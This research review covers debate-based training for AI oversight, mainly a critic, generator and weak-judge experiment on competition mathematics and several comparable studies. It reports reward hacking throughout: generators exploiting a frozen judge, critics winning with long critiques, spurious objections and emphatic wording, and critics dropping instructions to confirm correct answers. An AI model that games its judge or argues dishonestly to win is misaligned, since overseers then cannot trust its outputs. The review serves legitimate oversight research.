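In the tests described so far, researchers did not train the models to debate. The original proposal was to train the debaters, which is a harder test because training searches for whatever wins. A judge may be safe from an untrained debater if its weakness is one that debaters would rarely come across by chance.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported in 2024 that training debaters had, for the first time, made a judge significantly more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues had a model argue against itself about stories that the judge could not read, then trained it on the results. An attempt by Radhakrishnan in 2023 had not produced a significant improvement. One of the researchers reports in a talk on the work, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that debate was the only format in which stronger debaters significantly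 improved the judge's accuracy.

The stories gave the judge a reason to need the debaters. Because the researchers assigned both answers, training could improve the arguments but could not make the model answer more questions correctly. Developers would mainly want a model that answers more questions correctly, because they could then use it without holding a debate every time.

### A critic that keeps the judge accurate

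Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained for that result in August 2026. They used competition mathematics problems, and training went as follows:

1. The generator, a model of about the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a solution.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes on whether the final answer is right.
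4. Training makes the model more likely to write solutions that the judge accepts and critiques that lead it to reject a solution.

The judge was *frozen*, meaning it did not change during training. By itself, it could solve about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The generator started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they also trained one version on the judge's votes without a critic, and another on the true answers without a judge.

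| What the model trained on | Highest accuracy | Judge's ability to tell right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, no critic | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Judge's verdicts, with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | No judge |

Training on true answers shows roughly how much the model could have learned. The model scored 77.30 when trained on true answers and 72.63 when trained on the judge's verdicts alone, a gap of 4.67 points. Adding the critic raised the score by 2.11 points to 74.74, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap.

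That percentage is uncertain because it is a ratio of two small differences. If debate's real peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. If the real peak for training on true answers were 75.9%, the lower end of its interval, debate would have recovered 66%. The result for training on true answers comes from a single run. The intervals are also too narrow, because the researchers counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

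### Why steady judgement matters more than the peak

The two-point gain is small and matters less than what happened after the peak. Accuracy stayed near its peak when the judge had a critic, but without one the judge accepted more and more solutions while fewer of them were right.

An example with invented figures shows how the judge's votes can mislead a developer. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right throughout.

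| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| All solutions accepted | 73% | 96% |
| Judge's accuracy | 83% | 72% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.58 | 0.20 |

Training rewards only the acceptance rate, which has risen from 73% to 96% although the solutions are no better. The judge's accuracy has dropped by only 11 points, but the Matthews correlation shows that the judge can now hardly tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

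A developer who knows the true answers can stop at the peak of 72.6%, but she wouldn't need a judge. When nobody knows the answer, a developer sees only the rising acceptance rate, which encourages her to continue past the peak. A method that stays near its best level without anybody choosing when to stop is therefore much more useful to her than one that scores two points higher at a peak she can't identify.

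Some of this stability may come from slower learning, which would postpone reward hacking. To keep the two roles from disrupting each other's training, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues reduced the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train the generator. Slower learning would not so easily explain the higher peak. Training a version without a critic equally slowly would help to separate the critic's effect from that of slower learning.

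Other tests in the same paper support the idea that the critic helps. The researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. A critic helped this judge, and a rebuttal from the generator helped further. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge could train a generator to nearly the accuracy that the standard judge achieved with a critic alone. Rebuttals gave no advantage with the standard judge. This suggests that Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing may not hold in training when the judge is very weak.

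The researchers also told the generator to give wrong answers. Accuracy began much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak because solving the problem was the easier way to win. The result is encouraging, but the test was mild, because an instruction is much easier to override than a goal a system acquired through training.

### Why the critiques needed a word limit

The critic's reward depended only on making the judge reject the solution. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long critiques. Kenton and colleagues also reported, in a summary of their work published by Google DeepMind's alignment team, that accuracy collapsed.

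The model learns from the difference in reward between correct and incorrect solutions. If correct solutions usually get six votes out of eight and incorrect ones get two, the model learns to write correct ones. If the critic wins every vote against both, both get the same reward and the model learns nothing about mathematics.

The researchers therefore penalised critiques that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and training was stable at all three. The critic's hidden reasoning had no length limit. Hackenburg and colleagues had seen a similar effect in people, when an AI persuader lost its lead over human debaters once it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. A short limit helps a judge that is easily swayed by length, but it can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error or difficult argument in enough detail for the judge to follow.

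Even with the limit, the critics did not argue entirely honestly. The researchers had told some of them to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often did. By the end, the reward had overridden this instruction. These critics rarely conceded anything, and they relied partly on emphatic language and objections to the wording of the problem.

Kenton and colleagues regard this as tolerable because a developer would keep only the generator's first answer. The critic may lie as long as its presence teaches the generator to answer correctly. This aim is more modest than the original one, which was to make honesty the best strategy for both debaters. Because the critic may lie, a person reading the debate to check an answer could not rely on the critic's claims.

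In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to train a critic to say whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. But when they rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its votes too rarely or too erratically for the critic to learn from them. A critic that can tell whether a solution is right may still be unable to convince the judge.

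### Two less favourable results

Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar design, with a model that solved mathematics problems, a critic and a weaker judge. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became worse.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think the problems were too easy. The model could solve most of them before training, and the judge could already recognise most of the right answers, so Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to make room for improvement. This explanation is plausible because a critic that rarely finds a real error can improve its results mainly by becoming more persuasive. But the experiments also differed in their models, judge strength and limits on the critic, and no one has varied these one at a time.

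The two results are also closer than they first appear. In both, a critic made the generator more accurate than it would have been with the judge alone, at least when the judge was weak. And Kenton, Janzer and colleagues say that, with current models and rules, debate training probably leads models to exploit the judge by default, though they found limits that prevented the worst of it on one kind of task.

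In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment asked whether the critic needs training. Because training is expensive, they imitated it by selecting from many attempts. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A judge scored the results, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each side picked its most successful attempt out of about ten. The tests with rebuttals required more than 50,000 responses per problem.

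On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, a form of reward hacking that occurs without any training. Adding a critic largely prevented this, but selecting the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. Rebuttals helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs, where giving the model more time to think helped more than debate.

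If ordinary critiques are enough, there is much less reason to train two systems against each other. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues concluded that ordinary critiques are not enough, because in their preliminary runs a critic that did not learn alongside the generator was no better than no critic, and sometimes worse.

The methods may explain the disagreement. Training can discover a way of writing that works on the judge whatever the problem is, whereas selection can only choose from what the model already writes for each problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found signs of this when they trained on a fifth of the problems. Skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more readily than skill at solving them. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough until the generator learns to evade it. Gould and colleagues also had only 28 problems in their main analysis, and their critics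 had no hidden reasoning, so the critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one.

Rules based on theory do not guarantee success either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used a version of prover-estimator debate to train language models on questions about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

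### What mathematics can show about other questions

Every training experiment that measured correct solutions used problems whose answers a computer can check. That kind of check is not available for questions such as whether a research plan is sound or a summary of a long document is fair.

Mathematics is useful for detecting reward hacking because answers can be checked independently of the judge, which shows when the judge's approval rises while accuracy falls. Mathematics also offers good conditions for judging, so a method that fails to protect a judge there is unlikely to protect a judge of research plans. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about research plans, because a correct solution to a competition problem is close to a demonstrable answer, the kind on which one person with the right argument can convince a whole group. A judge of a research plan may have nothing comparable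 to rely on, and may find it much harder to tell a plausible or flattering argument from a sound one.

The problems are also short, so a judge who doubts one step can often work through it. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can find the faulty step. The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment could also solve two-thirds of the problems without help. It was weaker than the debaters, but the gap in ability was much smaller than it would be between a person and a system far beyond human ability.

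Testing debate on mathematics may make it look worse than it is, because the judge had to assess the final answer, not the reasoning. Even if the critic exposed a faulty step, the answer might still be correct, and the judge would have to solve the problem to find out. If the judge were assessing the reasoning itself, pointing out the error would be enough.

To test debate on questions without checkable answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model's judgement as a substitute for the truth. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It describes models trained on the verdicts of AI judges, with another AI system acting as the gold standard. Models trained with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict also scored well by the gold standard, but they did so by learning to write answers that exploited weaknesses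 in AI judges. These answers also scored well on a widely used benchmark that relies on a different judge. If a stronger judge shares a weakness with a weaker one, it may approve the same answers that fooled the weaker judge.

Human experts could check a sample of answers more independently, though they would be slow and would sometimes disagree. Researchers could also plant known errors in research plans or summaries and count how many the judge catches with and without a critic. This test would cover only the kinds of errors they thought to plant, and training may produce others.
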